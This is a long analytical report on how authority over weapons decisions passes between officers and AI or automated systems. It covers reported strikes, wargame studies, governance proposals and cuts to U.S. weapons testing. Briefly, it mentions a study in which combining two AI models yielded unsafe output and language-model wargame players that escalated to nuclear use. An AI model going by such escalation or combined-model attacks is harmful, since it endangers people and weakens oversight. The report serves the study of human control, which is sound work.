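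Press reports citing U.S. officials attribute the strike on the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. These failures have different remedies. If an old record still listed the school as a military site, a careful officer looking at the same record could also have approved the strike. If somebody raised a warning and it never reached the person who approved the strike, the fault lay in how the staff passed on information. Only the explanation that people relied too much on AI makes the division of work between person and machine the main problem.

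Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but also that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His assurance about who decides is less reliable because Anthropic can't see what its model did.

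The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the public doesn't know whether a person or the software first proposed the building as a target, how old the imagery was, what the approving officer saw, or how long that officer took. Without those facts, it is unclear whether authority moved between people and software at all, and Minab can't count as evidence for or against any rule on authority.

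People made a similar mistake without AI in 1999, when U.S. aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Intelligence staff had picked the wrong building, and the databases meant for catching such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. AI may have made such an error more likely in Iran, by speeding up the work or by making an old record look recently checked, but one strike isn't enough evidence to establish that.

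### What wartime reports leave out

Armed forces have good reasons for some of their secrecy. An enemy who knew how Patriot recognizes a missile, or when a drone stops accepting its pilot's commands, could exploit that knowledge. But secrecy also covers matters of little use to an enemy, such as how often officers rejected a machine's recommendation. Outsiders therefore have to rely on leaks and denials.

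Journalists also see very few of the decisions. Suppose two headquarters each make five wrongful strikes that become public. If one approved 500 targets and the other 50,000, their error rates are 1 percent and 0.01 percent, yet the press coverage could look the same. Journalists also rarely report cases in which an officer saw that a recommended target was a clinic and rejected it, although such decisions are needed to judge whether human control works.

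Which events come to light depends on who reports them. Investigators and journalists look for disasters, so Patriot, Gaza and Minab are known mainly through their failures. In Ukraine, many of the figures come from people who build or promote the drones, and they have more reason to report hits than misses. Combining the cases wouldn't cancel these biases, because they affect different systems.

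None of the wartime cases has a proper comparison group either. One is needed because people also make terrible mistakes when they have full control. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after reporting that it was descending towards them when their own system's data showed it climbing. Judging a transfer rule by its accidents alone would be unfair if crews with full control did worse, and so far no armed force has published figures for both arrangements.

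The Tornado shootdown is the best documented of the wartime failures, partly because the two airmen killed were British and the forces that fired were American. Britain held its own inquiry alongside the American one, shared evidence with it and published a six-page summary, which gives the time the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire.

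## What can wargames and tabletop exercises show about delegating authority?

Armed forces rarely publish a commander's reasons for letting a machine decide. In a wargame, researchers can watch people make that choice, ask for their reasons, and run the same crisis again with one detail changed. Players in several games have chosen how much autonomy to give a weapon, or dealt with the aftermath when one killed the wrong people. But none of the main public studies has assigned some teams to require human approval throughout, others to delegate throughout, and others to shift authority during the game, then compared the results.

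### From discussion to experiment

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario without moving real or simulated forces. A facilitator might announce that a ship has lost its link to a drone and ask who now decides whether the drone attacks. The answers can expose gaps in a plan, such as two officers who each think the other is in charge, without putting real forces at risk.

Wargames add consequences to players' decisions. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, lists human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario as the ingredients of a wargame. In a seminar wargame, teams discuss each move and experts judge what happens next. Such games usually run once, which can be enough to change minds. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) gives the example of Proud Prophet, a 1983 U.S. game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped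 turn U.S. policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. A single game can reveal a danger nobody had considered, but it can't show how likely that danger is or what caused it.

In an experimental wargame, many teams play the same simplified scenario and researchers vary one feature, ideally assigning it to teams at random. If teams with an AI adviser behave differently from teams without one, the adviser is the likely cause. Simplifying the scenario makes the game repeatable but less realistic, because any rule the designers remove may matter in a real headquarters.

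All these formats can record when commanders delegate and which authority they believe they have kept, and games with an opposing team can also record how an opponent reacts. The formats can seldom measure how long a person needs to take back control. Drivers take back control of a car in seconds, but one turn in a game may stand for hours or days, and the clock usually stops while players talk.

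### Autonomy as a threat

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the U.S. research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which players could change how autonomous their systems were and did so to signal resolve to the other side. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation.

The formal switching rules transfer authority based on workload, delay or decision quality. The signalling result adds deterrence as a trigger. A captain might switch to automatic even while the crew is coping well, because an enemy who thinks nobody on board can hesitate may stay away. Returning to manual could then look like backing down, so the captain might stay in automatic after the attack has eased.

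RAND called the report exploratory and recommended more games. Human players escalate too, so without a version of the game in which people made every decision, it is hard to know how much of the escalation came from machine speed.

### A drone or a pilot

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran games with such a comparison for *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He put national security professionals into a crisis in which an opponent had shot down an aircraft. He told some teams that the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew. The games were nearly identical and ran at the same time, as he explained in *War on the Rocks*. He then checked the findings with a survey experiment.

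Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk, reports that no team that lost a drone proposed a retaliatory strike, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate. A split this clean is convincing even from a few games. If the type of aircraft made no difference, randomly assigning three teams to each group would put all three retaliating teams in the crewed group only one time in 20. With four teams in each group, the chance would be one in 70.

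Lin-Greenberg also argues that drones make leaders more willing to start confrontations, because no pilot is at risk. A scenario that begins with a shootdown can't test this, because the players don't decide whether to send the aircraft. Similarly, a game that starts with the machine in charge can show how people deal with its mistakes, but not whether they would have put it in charge.

Lin-Greenberg's drones were remotely piloted, so a person still made the decisions. His results are therefore about losing a machine, not delegating authority to one. An opponent might react differently to an attack that a machine chose by itself.

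### 214 experts and an automatic defence

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes the game closest to the example of the ship's officer and the 12 tracks. The 214 players had military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds. They worked in 48 teams, playing senior U.S. officials in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where small Chinese militia vessels were harassing an American carrier group.

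The group's commander had asked for permission to use a new AI defence system. Teams could recommend letting it choose targets and fire, letting it choose targets while people fired, or leaving both to people. They could also order the ships to hold fire. The researchers told some teams that the system assessed threats correctly 70–85 percent of the time, and others 95–99 percent. They also varied how well the crew had trained on it.

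Neither accuracy nor training had a statistically significant effect on what the teams recommended. This is surprising because the difference in accuracy is large. Out of 12 tracks, the weaker system would misjudge about two to four on average, while the stronger one would misjudge fewer than one. By contrast, the West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study gave more weight to a source described as thoroughly tested.

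The result doesn't prove that experts ignore accuracy. If the researchers split the teams evenly, 24 heard each accuracy figure, and a comparison of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more. Teams could also select several orders at once, including both automatic fire and full human control, which makes it less clear what they meant to delegate. A better form would make them choose one arrangement for each kind of target.

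The briefing also favoured automation. It told players that crews were overtasked, that existing defences couldn't respond fast enough, and that full autonomy would make the system 25 to 30 percent more effective. A team that recommended automatic fire may have just accepted these claims.

In the second move, the president had deployed the system regardless of the team's recommendation, and the system had killed Chinese fishermen. Giving every team the same accident made their responses easier to compare. But a team that had insisted on human control had to deal with the results of a choice it had rejected, and no team learned how its recommendation would have turned out. Teams responded differently depending on whether China then sought to escalate or keep the status quo.

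Lamparth and colleagues also scored how aggressive each team was. They counted all three ways of controlling the weapon as aggressive, including the one in which people chose the targets and fired. That may be reasonable for a study of escalation, but it means the score can't show whether teams that delegated more were more aggressive.

### Other games, and what they varied

Only one of the other games directly compared different degrees of machine control. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial board game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. The game did not include switching between these two arrangements. The researchers also had to write the rules and combat statistics for vehicles that didn't exist yet, so the outcome partly reflects their own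 estimates.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a randomized experiment from early 2023 that varied how much players knew about a rival's use of AI. The players had at least ten years of national security experience. The experiment can show how commanders react to an opponent's delegation, but not how well delegation works for their own side.

More recent exercises have mostly had other aims. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) describes a tabletop exercise that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held at five regional consultations in 2025. Participants played officials with two months to buy three AI systems: one for electronic warfare, a swarm of surveillance drones, and decision-support software for commanders. For each system, they voted for three of ten safeguards.

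Their priorities depended on the system's job. For the drones, they favoured reliability and regular performance reviews. For the decision-support software, they put much more weight on repeated legal reviews, along with reliability and access to information such as training data. This suggests officials would want different evidence before delegating different functions. But none of the ten safeguards specified who would decide during an operation, or when that would change. A second part of the exercise covered using the systems and responding to incidents, but the European and North American session ran out of time for it.

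In November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway ran a game called Frontlines of Rasputitsa to see how well AI could help run wargames. According to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), AI playing alone told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. It did better when helping people and working from more strictly formatted rules. The same month, NATO defence attachés played against an AI adversary in a fictional Arctic crisis. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) says the aim was to test whether the AI could pass for a state, not to evaluate the attachés' decisions.

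### Asking people what they would accept

Scoring a game about delegation requires knowing which outcomes matter most. In *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2024) used a structured discussion to draw out the values behind such judgments. In the scenario, an armed drone protecting soldiers who were clearing a road of bombs detected movement behind a rock. Experts ranked six options from most to least acceptable, discussed the values at stake, and ranked the options again. Fourteen experts took part, and 12 gave usable answers.

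| Option | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize weapons and only warn the soldiers | 1 | 1 |
| Recognize weapons and ask permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| Also identify the people as opponents with 99% confidence, and ask permission | 3 | 3 |
| Recognize weapons and attack automatically | 4 | 5 |
| Also identify the people with 99% confidence, and attack automatically | 5 | 4 |
| None of these is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

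The experts clearly preferred to keep a person in the loop, but they ranked asking permission lower when the drone had also identified the people by their faces. Their comments help explain why. One participant objected to the image recognition on privacy grounds, and a computer-vision expert considered 99 percent certainty too low. Military participants saw the same figure as a sign of greater reliability.

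Verdiesen concludes that discussing values changed how people saw the options. The evidence is weak, because only two neighbouring options swapped places in the ranking and no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion. The rankings also don't show which option would protect the soldiers best. Participants named a late response as one of the disadvantages, but none of them saw a warning arrive too late during the discussion.

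The method is more useful for preparing a test. Before a game, a navy could ask officers and lawyers to rank possible outcomes, deciding, for example, whether shooting down one airliner is worse than letting two missiles through. That would stop the designers from choosing how to weight the outcomes after seeing which arrangement won.

### How much can a game prove?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, write that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed had too few control runs and had not properly tested their results for statistical significance. Running more games with randomly assigned teams addresses the shortage of runs, and the Taiwan game, with 48 teams, shows that this is feasible.

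However, repeating a wargame doesn't correct a slanted scenario. If the briefing makes automation look necessary, it can bias all 48 teams in the same way. Designers can write several versions of the scenario, or let someone who prefers a different arrangement write one. If the same arrangement keeps doing best across versions, the designers' preferences are less likely to explain the result.

Players also have nothing real to lose. League and Dawson add that games make people more inclined to act than they would be in reality. Comparing teams helps if this bias affects every arrangement of authority equally, but it may not. An officer who must approve each shot might hesitate for fear of killing 200 airline passengers, while a player can approve at once, so a game could make human approval look faster than it is.

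Results may also depend on who plays. A retired general or a professor may know more about strategy than a serving captain but less about the equipment, and cadets and civilians have differed in how readily they follow wrong AI advice. Researchers can run the same game with several groups. If changing authority works better than fixed approval for both students and serving officers, the result is more likely to hold for other crews, even if the officers do better overall.

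### When language models take the players' seats

Using AI players would make it much cheaper to repeat wargames. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that the U.S. Air Force plans to use AI for both its own side and the enemy's. A senior official suggested building personas of commanders.

Lamparth and colleagues tested how well language models could replace the human teams in their wargame. GPT-3.5's choices did not differ significantly from the humans' on 16 of the 21 possible actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The newer models were also more likely than people to recommend that the AI choose targets while humans fired, so using them as players would have misrepresented how much experts delegate.

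The simulated players rarely disagreed with each other, which the researchers called "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the models' choices. All three models are now well out of date. Current ones would probably write more convincing arguments, but that wouldn't show that they delegate as people do.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, consider it a category error to treat games between language models as evidence about people. In their view, Kenneth Payne's study, in which three models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises, provides information about the models. Games played by people also produce a record of how a staff argued, which reports it discounted and how its members explained themselves afterwards.

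League and Dawson agree, but think machine decisions are worth studying too, because future decision-makers may be teams of people and AI. In their own three games, the models avoided war twice and used nuclear weapons only after one side was explicitly given the goal of settling the dispute on its terms. They acknowledge that three games with few runs can't establish the cause. They also warn that running one model a thousand times precisely measures that model, including its biases.

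Replacing the human players with language models would remove most of what a study of authority transfer is meant to observe. A model can answer when a researcher asks who controls a track, but its answer doesn't show whether a tired officer would know. Models could still draft scenario events, summarize the debriefing, or act as the machine that receives authority.

### One scenario, three cells

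A better test would assign the arrangement instead of letting players choose it. Suppose there are three cells of five officers, and each cell commands the air defence of ships escorting tankers through a strait. The organizers assign officers to cells at random, give every cell the same events, and script the machine's classification of each track so that the machine is equally accurate in all three.

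In the first cell, the machine may fire only at tracks that the officers approve. In the second, it fires throughout the game at everything it classifies as a missile. The third cell starts like the first, but when more than six tracks are waiting, the officers keep six and the machine decides the rest. The machine also takes over a ship's defence if the link to that ship fails. The officers regain authority once the link works and the number of waiting tracks has stayed at three or fewer for two turns. Every cell can switch off all automatic fire in an emergency.

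Each turn represents 90 seconds and allows six checks, as in the earlier example. To check a track, an officer turns over a card showing what the track really is. Officers may also approve a track without checking it.

| Event | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Several quiet turns in which the machine is always right | Whether officers stop checking |
| Twelve tracks: nine missiles and three airliners, one of which the machine calls a missile | Whether the cell can stop missiles without hitting airliners |
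| The link to one ship fails for a turn | Whether officers know who now decides for that ship |
| Headquarters forbids firing east of a line, but the machine still follows the old rules | Whether officers notice and intervene |
| The attack eases to two tracks | Whether authority returns, and whether officers realize it |

When the 12 tracks appear, the first cell can check only six. If it picks them at random and holds fire on the others, it will stop 4.5 missiles on average, assuming every shot hits. The second cell will stop all nine missiles but also shoot down an airliner. The third can also stop all nine, and it will spare the airliner if that track is among the six the officers keep. The chance of that is 50 percent if they choose at random, and should be higher if they look for tracks near the civil air route.

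A designer could easily rig the result by choosing the machine's errors. If the machine made no mistakes, fixed delegation would be perfect. The organizers should therefore prepare versions with different machine errors and pick one at random for each set of three cells.

For every track, the log should record who had authority, whether anyone checked, what they decided and why. At the end of each turn, each officer should privately write down who they think controls each track. Comparing these notes with the log shows where officers wrongly believed they still had authority. The log should also record refusals and emergency stops, as well as batch approvals, since a cell that approves "everything from the north" has delegated the decision regardless of its instructions.

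| Arrangement | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Fixed human approval | More missiles get through than in the other cells, or officers approve tracks in batches without checking |
| Fixed delegation | The machine hits more airliners or breaks the new firing rule more often than in the other cells, or officers resort to the emergency stop |
| Changing authority | Total losses, weighted as agreed beforehand, are no lower than under the better fixed arrangement; officers are wrong about who controls more than one track in ten; or authority fails to return |

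Since the game can't measure takeover time, the organizers have to assume a penalty, such as losing one check whenever authority returns to the officers. They should repeat the game with other penalties. If changing authority works better than leaving it fixed when a takeover loses one check, but worse when it loses three, the choice depends on how long real crews take, which has to be measured in a simulator.

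The organizers would need to study the opponent's reaction separately, because if live opponents could respond to each cell, the three cells would soon face different attacks. Instead, a fourth group could see only what an enemy would see of each cell's behaviour and write down what it would do next. Its answers would not change the script, so the organizers could still compare the three cells. If the group became more cautious or more inclined to strike first whenever a cell switched to automatic, that would be evidence of what the switch signals to an enemy.

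## Why is the evidence missing, and is a transfer framework needed at all?

Navies already have simulators, trained crews and software that can take over part of an air-defence officer's work. They have the technical means to compare a switching rule with a fixed allocation, yet the public record contains no such comparison for a command decision. A common explanation is that test organisations certify equipment, while the success of a transfer depends on how the operator and the machine work together.

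### Claim, evidence and argument

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 military testing practices and organised their analysis around the assurance case, a structured justification for trusting a system. An assurance case consists of a claim about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence in the form of testers' observations, and an argument for why observations made in a test support a claim about the system in use.

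On the ship with 12 tracks, the claim might be that the officer can take a track back from the machine in time to check it. The evidence might be that officers did this in 48 of 50 simulator runs. The argument would have to show that the simulator's attacks, crews and software resemble those at sea. If the simulator crews were rested and the crew at sea has been awake for 20 hours, the argument fails even though the evidence is accurate.

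Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weak link for agentic AI systems, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and sources of information. They identified eight assumptions behind established tests and found that agentic systems weaken all of them.

| Group | What testers assume | How an agentic system could break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability (three assumptions) | They can describe in advance what the system may do, what inputs it will receive and what it will connect to | A planning tool finds and uses sources that nobody tested |
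| Stability (three) | Repeated runs are comparable, old results stay valid and the goal stays fixed | Two staffs give the same tool the same problem and get different plans |
| Composability (one) | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Supply, strike and reconnaissance plans are each sound but assume different timetables |
| Supervisability (one) | An operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to intervene | Recommendations arrive faster than the staff can review them, and approval becomes routine |

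The composability problem has some experimental support. In a study that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker got unsafe output from a combination of two AI models 43 percent of the time, but less than 3 percent of the time from either model alone. Similarly, a launcher that passed its tests and an officer who passed the training course could still fail when working together.

Supervisability matters most for authority transfer, but it is the only group that Richard and colleagues did not assess, because doing so requires experiments on people. They also argue that nobody can judge whether operators rely on a system the right amount without first measuring how well it performs. Researchers can make this easier by freezing the software for the length of an experiment, but the result would then apply only to that version.

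The review can't fully explain the gap. Its 240 practices come from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and the researchers inferred the problems from how the methods work, without testing an agentic system. The gap is also older than agentic AI. Patriot's software in 2003 was far simpler than an agentic system, and by Hawley's account nobody had tested whether its crews would catch its mistakes.

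U.S. law also allows testers to study the people who use a weapon, since it defines operational testing as testing in realistic combat conditions to find out whether the weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users. Auto GCAS's testers measured pilots' reactions because the system was required not to interfere with the pilot. Patriot's requirement for "positive human control" was vaguer and didn't lead to a comparable test. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that testers measure how people and machines work together when a requirement forces them to.

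### Hidden, or never gathered?

Secrecy is a good reason to be unsure how large the gap is, but a weaker explanation of why it exists. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that classified programmes may have solved problems that seem unsolved in public documents, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. A navy that had secretly validated a switching rule could rely on it even though outsiders couldn't check it. But Hawley, who worked on Patriot for decades, described evidence that was missing, not classified.

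The lack of an agreed measure of good control is also an obstacle. Hepworth and colleagues note that meaningful human control still has no universal definition or common technical standards. One navy's results may therefore be impossible to compare with another's. Even without a shared standard, however, a navy can count the missiles that got through and the airliners its crews hit. The missing standard better explains why results are hard to combine across studies than why so few studies exist.

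The events that matter are also rare. U.S. Patriot units had only 11 engagements in the 2003 war, and a link failure in the middle of a mass attack is rarer still. A simulator can produce such an event daily, but not under real conditions. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen stresses the gap between a demonstration and real use, citing self-driving cars, which companies tested mostly in sunny California and Arizona and which struggled with oddities such as broken traffic lights. Driverless taxis have since narrowed that gap by covering many millions of miles on public roads. No navy can practise on millions of real attacks, so navies will always depend more on simulators than taxi companies do.

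The scarcity of specialist operators explains why some studies are small, but not why organisers who already had the right people didn't report on transfers. Four naval experts evaluated TNO's boat interfaces, and perhaps four pilots flew in the STAR-SKY study. But the Israeli targeting experiments recruited 2,015 military personnel, and the U.S. Air Force had operators at all four of its AI planning events yet published no results on delegation or takeover.

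Software that changes after testing is a bigger problem for future evidence than it was for past evidence. If developers update a tool every two weeks and a test takes three months, the tested version is about six updates old when the results arrive. An agentic system can also change without an update. In one scenario by Richard and colleagues, a system maintains a naval task group's picture of the sea and passes its own inferences from one watch to the next, mixed with observations, and the incoming officer can't tell the two apart. The software version hasn't changed, so current practice doesn't call for a new test.

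### Fewer testers, faster fielding

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink. He wrote in a memo that redundant functions were affecting the department's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems", according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety.

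Sources differ on how many staff the office had before the cut. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists 89 authorised civilian posts. A letter released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) gives a figure of 126, citing the same audit. The GAO and the letter both put the number of civilian posts left after the cut at 30. By the GAO's count, the office lost two-thirds of its civilian posts within weeks, then recovered to 45, about half the original number, by January 2026.

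The number of weapon programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Before the staff cut, there were about three programmes for each authorised civilian post. With 30 posts there were almost six, and with 45 there would be just under four if the list stayed the same length. Some of those posts are administrative, so each person who oversees programmes is responsible for more than these averages. Not all of the reduction in programmes is a loss of scrutiny, because Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that some had been cancelled or merged. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight.

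Staff told the GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Some worried that the armed services could avoid certain tests by using "middle tier" acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons, though the GAO does not report that the services have done so. Congress provided $10.6 million in 2024 to expand oversight of this route, but by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

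The office still published its annual report in March 2026. By the end of July, its website no longer linked to any of its unclassified annual reports. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture", according to POGO, a watchdog group. POGO found that the files were still on the site in mid-August, though unlinked, and posted copies. Since the reports had been public for years, removing the links probably hindered American researchers more than foreign intelligence services.

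The gap was already visible on Patriot in 2003, so the cuts can't have caused it. The GAO doesn't say whether the office had ever tested transfers of authority. But the cuts make the gap harder to close, because testing an officer and a machine together requires specialists in both weapons and human performance, and the office has lost expertise.

The case for fielding quickly also deserves weight. A unit under drone attack today may be safer with an imperfect automatic mode than with none, and early use could produce evidence if units recorded who made each decision. Speed and testing also conflict less than the memo implies. The letter to Hegseth cites an earlier GAO finding that Pentagon policies for most weapons spending largely leave out involving testers early. Hawley made much the same complaint about Patriot.

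### Settling authority before the mission

Another response is that armed forces don't need a framework for transferring authority during a mission, because they should settle how to allocate it beforehand. This objection is strong because planners at headquarters have hours and can consult lawyers, while the ship's officer has 90 seconds. Every transfer can also cause confusion, as the accidental Patriot launch in Iraq showed. And no published experiment has shown that changing authority works better than a good fixed allocation for command decisions.

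The most ambitious version is *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), by Elise Annett and James Giordano of the U.S. National Defense University. They argue that final approval comes too late, because by then algorithms may have positioned forces and ranked targets. Asking for approval at every earlier step would lose the machine's speed, so they would build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights. Their concern fits the Air Force's planning experiments, in which the software's ranking largely determined which options an officer would have time to read.

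The full article in Breaking Defense describes the system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), much as an audio engineer splits sound into low and high notes. Low frequencies represent slow-changing factors, such as the mission's aim and policy limits, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(f), turns each part up or down to produce the system's actual behaviour, S(f). However, the graph's caption gives S(f) a different meaning, "supervisory constraints".

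The mathematics also omits the distinction that matters most on the ship, between firing at a missile and firing at an airliner. The two reactions are equally quick, so a weight that depends only on frequency is the same for both. The machine would need separate constraints to distinguish them, and it would still have to identify each track correctly.

Annett and Giordano want to treat authority as a matter of degree, using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. That might suit a planning tool whose advice a commander can weigh. But the decision to launch a missile is yes or no, so a 70 percent share of authority has to be converted into one or the other at some point. The article contains no experiment, simulation or worked example showing how.

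*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) also keeps transfers in its model. The model includes compulsory human checkpoints at "defined escalation thresholds" and varies the level of autonomy with the mission. High-risk situations call for more human involvement, while urgent ones can use more autonomy. The ship's 12 tracks are both high-risk and urgent, so these two principles conflict.

### Advance control directives

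Kate Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, modelled her proposal on the advance care directive used in medicine, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. In an advance control directive, a commander would authorise what a machine may do later, when nobody can supervise it properly. Devitt intends this for operations too fast for people to follow, such as automatic cyber defence, and too slow to hold their attention, such as long undersea patrols.

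Before signing a directive, commanders would rehearse with the system in simulation, slowing down fast operations and speeding up slow ones until a person could judge each decision. Devitt lists nine things a directive could contain, including the authorised missions, the terrain and weather it covers, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, and the records the machine must keep. A written directive gives testers more to work with than a weighting function does, because they can check whether a drone stayed within what was authorised.

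Devitt acknowledges that the medical evidence is discouraging. Care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but she cites extensive evidence that they often have no link to the outcomes that matter. Clinical conditions change quickly, and it is hard to discuss every possible course of an illness beforehand. Devitt replies that a machine can be limited to a narrower set of functions and, unlike a patient, won't change its mind. The narrower scope should help, but the constancy may not, because a doctor can at least reconsider when an illness takes an unexpected turn.

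War is no more predictable. Devitt herself quotes Helmuth von Moltke, the 19th-century Prussian general, that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. She also cites the battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. Her chapter reports no trials of the idea. None of its nine items explicitly addresses what the machine should do in a situation the directive doesn't cover.

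### Meaningful human command

The Prussian army used an early form of mission command to deal with unforeseen events. Hepworth and colleagues propose extending mission command to machines under the name "meaningful human command". They argue that direct control wastes a machine's speed and depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

Their demonstration is a short story in which a soldier is badly wounded, enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, and a commander sends the soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one across open ground, a partly covered one, and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a deviation would add more than 5 percent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

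The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent and is within its authority. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 percent, so the vehicle sends a message to the commander, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

Authority changes twice in this scene. Crossing the 5 percent limit brings the commander into the decision, and the lost link leaves the vehicle to decide alone. The order covers the limit but not a lost link, and it doesn't make clear whether the vehicle must wait for an answer after notifying the commander. Carrying on was probably right because a wounded soldier was on board. An armed drone that continued an attack beyond its limits without an answer would violate the Pentagon's directive.

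Hepworth and colleagues made up the story in which the vehicle succeeds, so its success isn't evidence for the proposal. They also assume that the missing evidence exists, since the vehicle's AI in the story has been "trained, evaluated and certified" for such missions in the preceding months. The closest they come to data on authority is another team's finding that U.S. cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed robots than in teams where machines gave the directions. That finding measures what future officers would accept, but provides little evidence about how well either arrangement works.

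### When the limit is reached

Moltke's point supports changing authority during a mission, but it also weakens the case for many of the rules for doing so. A rule that gives the machine control when the link drops is itself a plan, and such rules help only with events that somebody anticipated. For anything else, a person has to notice the problem and step in. Unforeseen events are therefore a better argument for keeping people able to take over than for adding more automatic triggers.

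Schraagen argues that people should decide in advance what a weapon is for and set the constraints within which it acts, an arrangement he calls bounded autonomy. He still expects control to shift when conditions exceed what a machine can handle, and warns that people who have been out of the loop for a long time may lack the skill to take over. He adds that calling for "meaningful human control" isn't enough to deal with these shifts.

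Suppose the ship's captain orders before the mission that the machine may never fire at a track near the civil air route, and that the officer decides what to do about those tracks. This fixed allocation sets a sensible limit, but if eight tracks appear near the route and the officer has time to check only six, someone or something still has to deal with the other two.

If each unchecked track has an independent 30 percent chance of being a missile and is otherwise an airliner, holding fire on both leaves a 51 percent chance (1 − 0.7²) that at least one missile gets through. Firing at both gives a 91 percent chance (1 − 0.3²) of hitting at least one airliner. The captain can choose the default in advance, and here holding fire looks better unless the missiles would probably sink the ship. But the captain needs to know how often attacks will exceed the officer's capacity, whether the officer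 will notice that two tracks remain unchecked, and whether a tired officer will follow the default or start guessing.

The objection is most convincing where stopping is harmless. A survey drone that leaves its assigned area can surface and wait for instructions, and testers mainly need to check that it does so and that someone answers. A full framework for transferring authority would be needless bureaucracy for such a drone. The objection is less convincing for a ship under attack, which can't pause its defence while the crew works out who should decide about the last two tracks.

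## Which studies would validate a framework?

A computer simulation can estimate how often an attack will bring more tracks than an officer can check. Researchers need trained crews in a simulator to find out whether a tired officer notices the unchecked tracks, and an exercise at sea to find out whether the same officer copes while the radio is failing. Failures that happen once in several thousand transfers will probably appear only in the logs of systems in service. A navy that wanted to validate a switching rule would need all four kinds of study. It would run them roughly in that order, because the early ones are cheap and can eliminate a bad rule before the exercise at sea.

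### What to record

The studies should share their measures, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a result from the simulator holds at sea.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to takeover | Time from the event that calls for a takeover to the person's first informed decision | Testers may stop the clock at the first button press |
| Successful takeovers | Share of all occasions calling for a takeover on which the person decided in time | Counting only attempts leaves out the occasions nobody noticed |
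| Decision quality | Losses after the transfer, weighted as agreed beforehand | A lucky outcome can hide a bad decision |
| Needless transfers | Share of transfers that did no better than leaving authority where it was | Only a simulation can rerun the same attack without the transfer |
| Seeded errors caught | Share of deliberately wrong recommendations that the person stopped | Someone who rejects everything scores 100 percent |
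| Agreement on authority | Share of spot checks in which the operator's belief about who holds a decision matches the system's log | Asking the question prompts the operator to look |

Suppose 50 events call for a takeover. The officer takes over in 45 of them, after 8 seconds on average, and never does in the other five. If testers leave out those five, the average is still 8 seconds. A better measure is the time within which the officer took over in 95 percent of all events. This measure correctly gives no time here, because the officer took over in only 90 percent of them.

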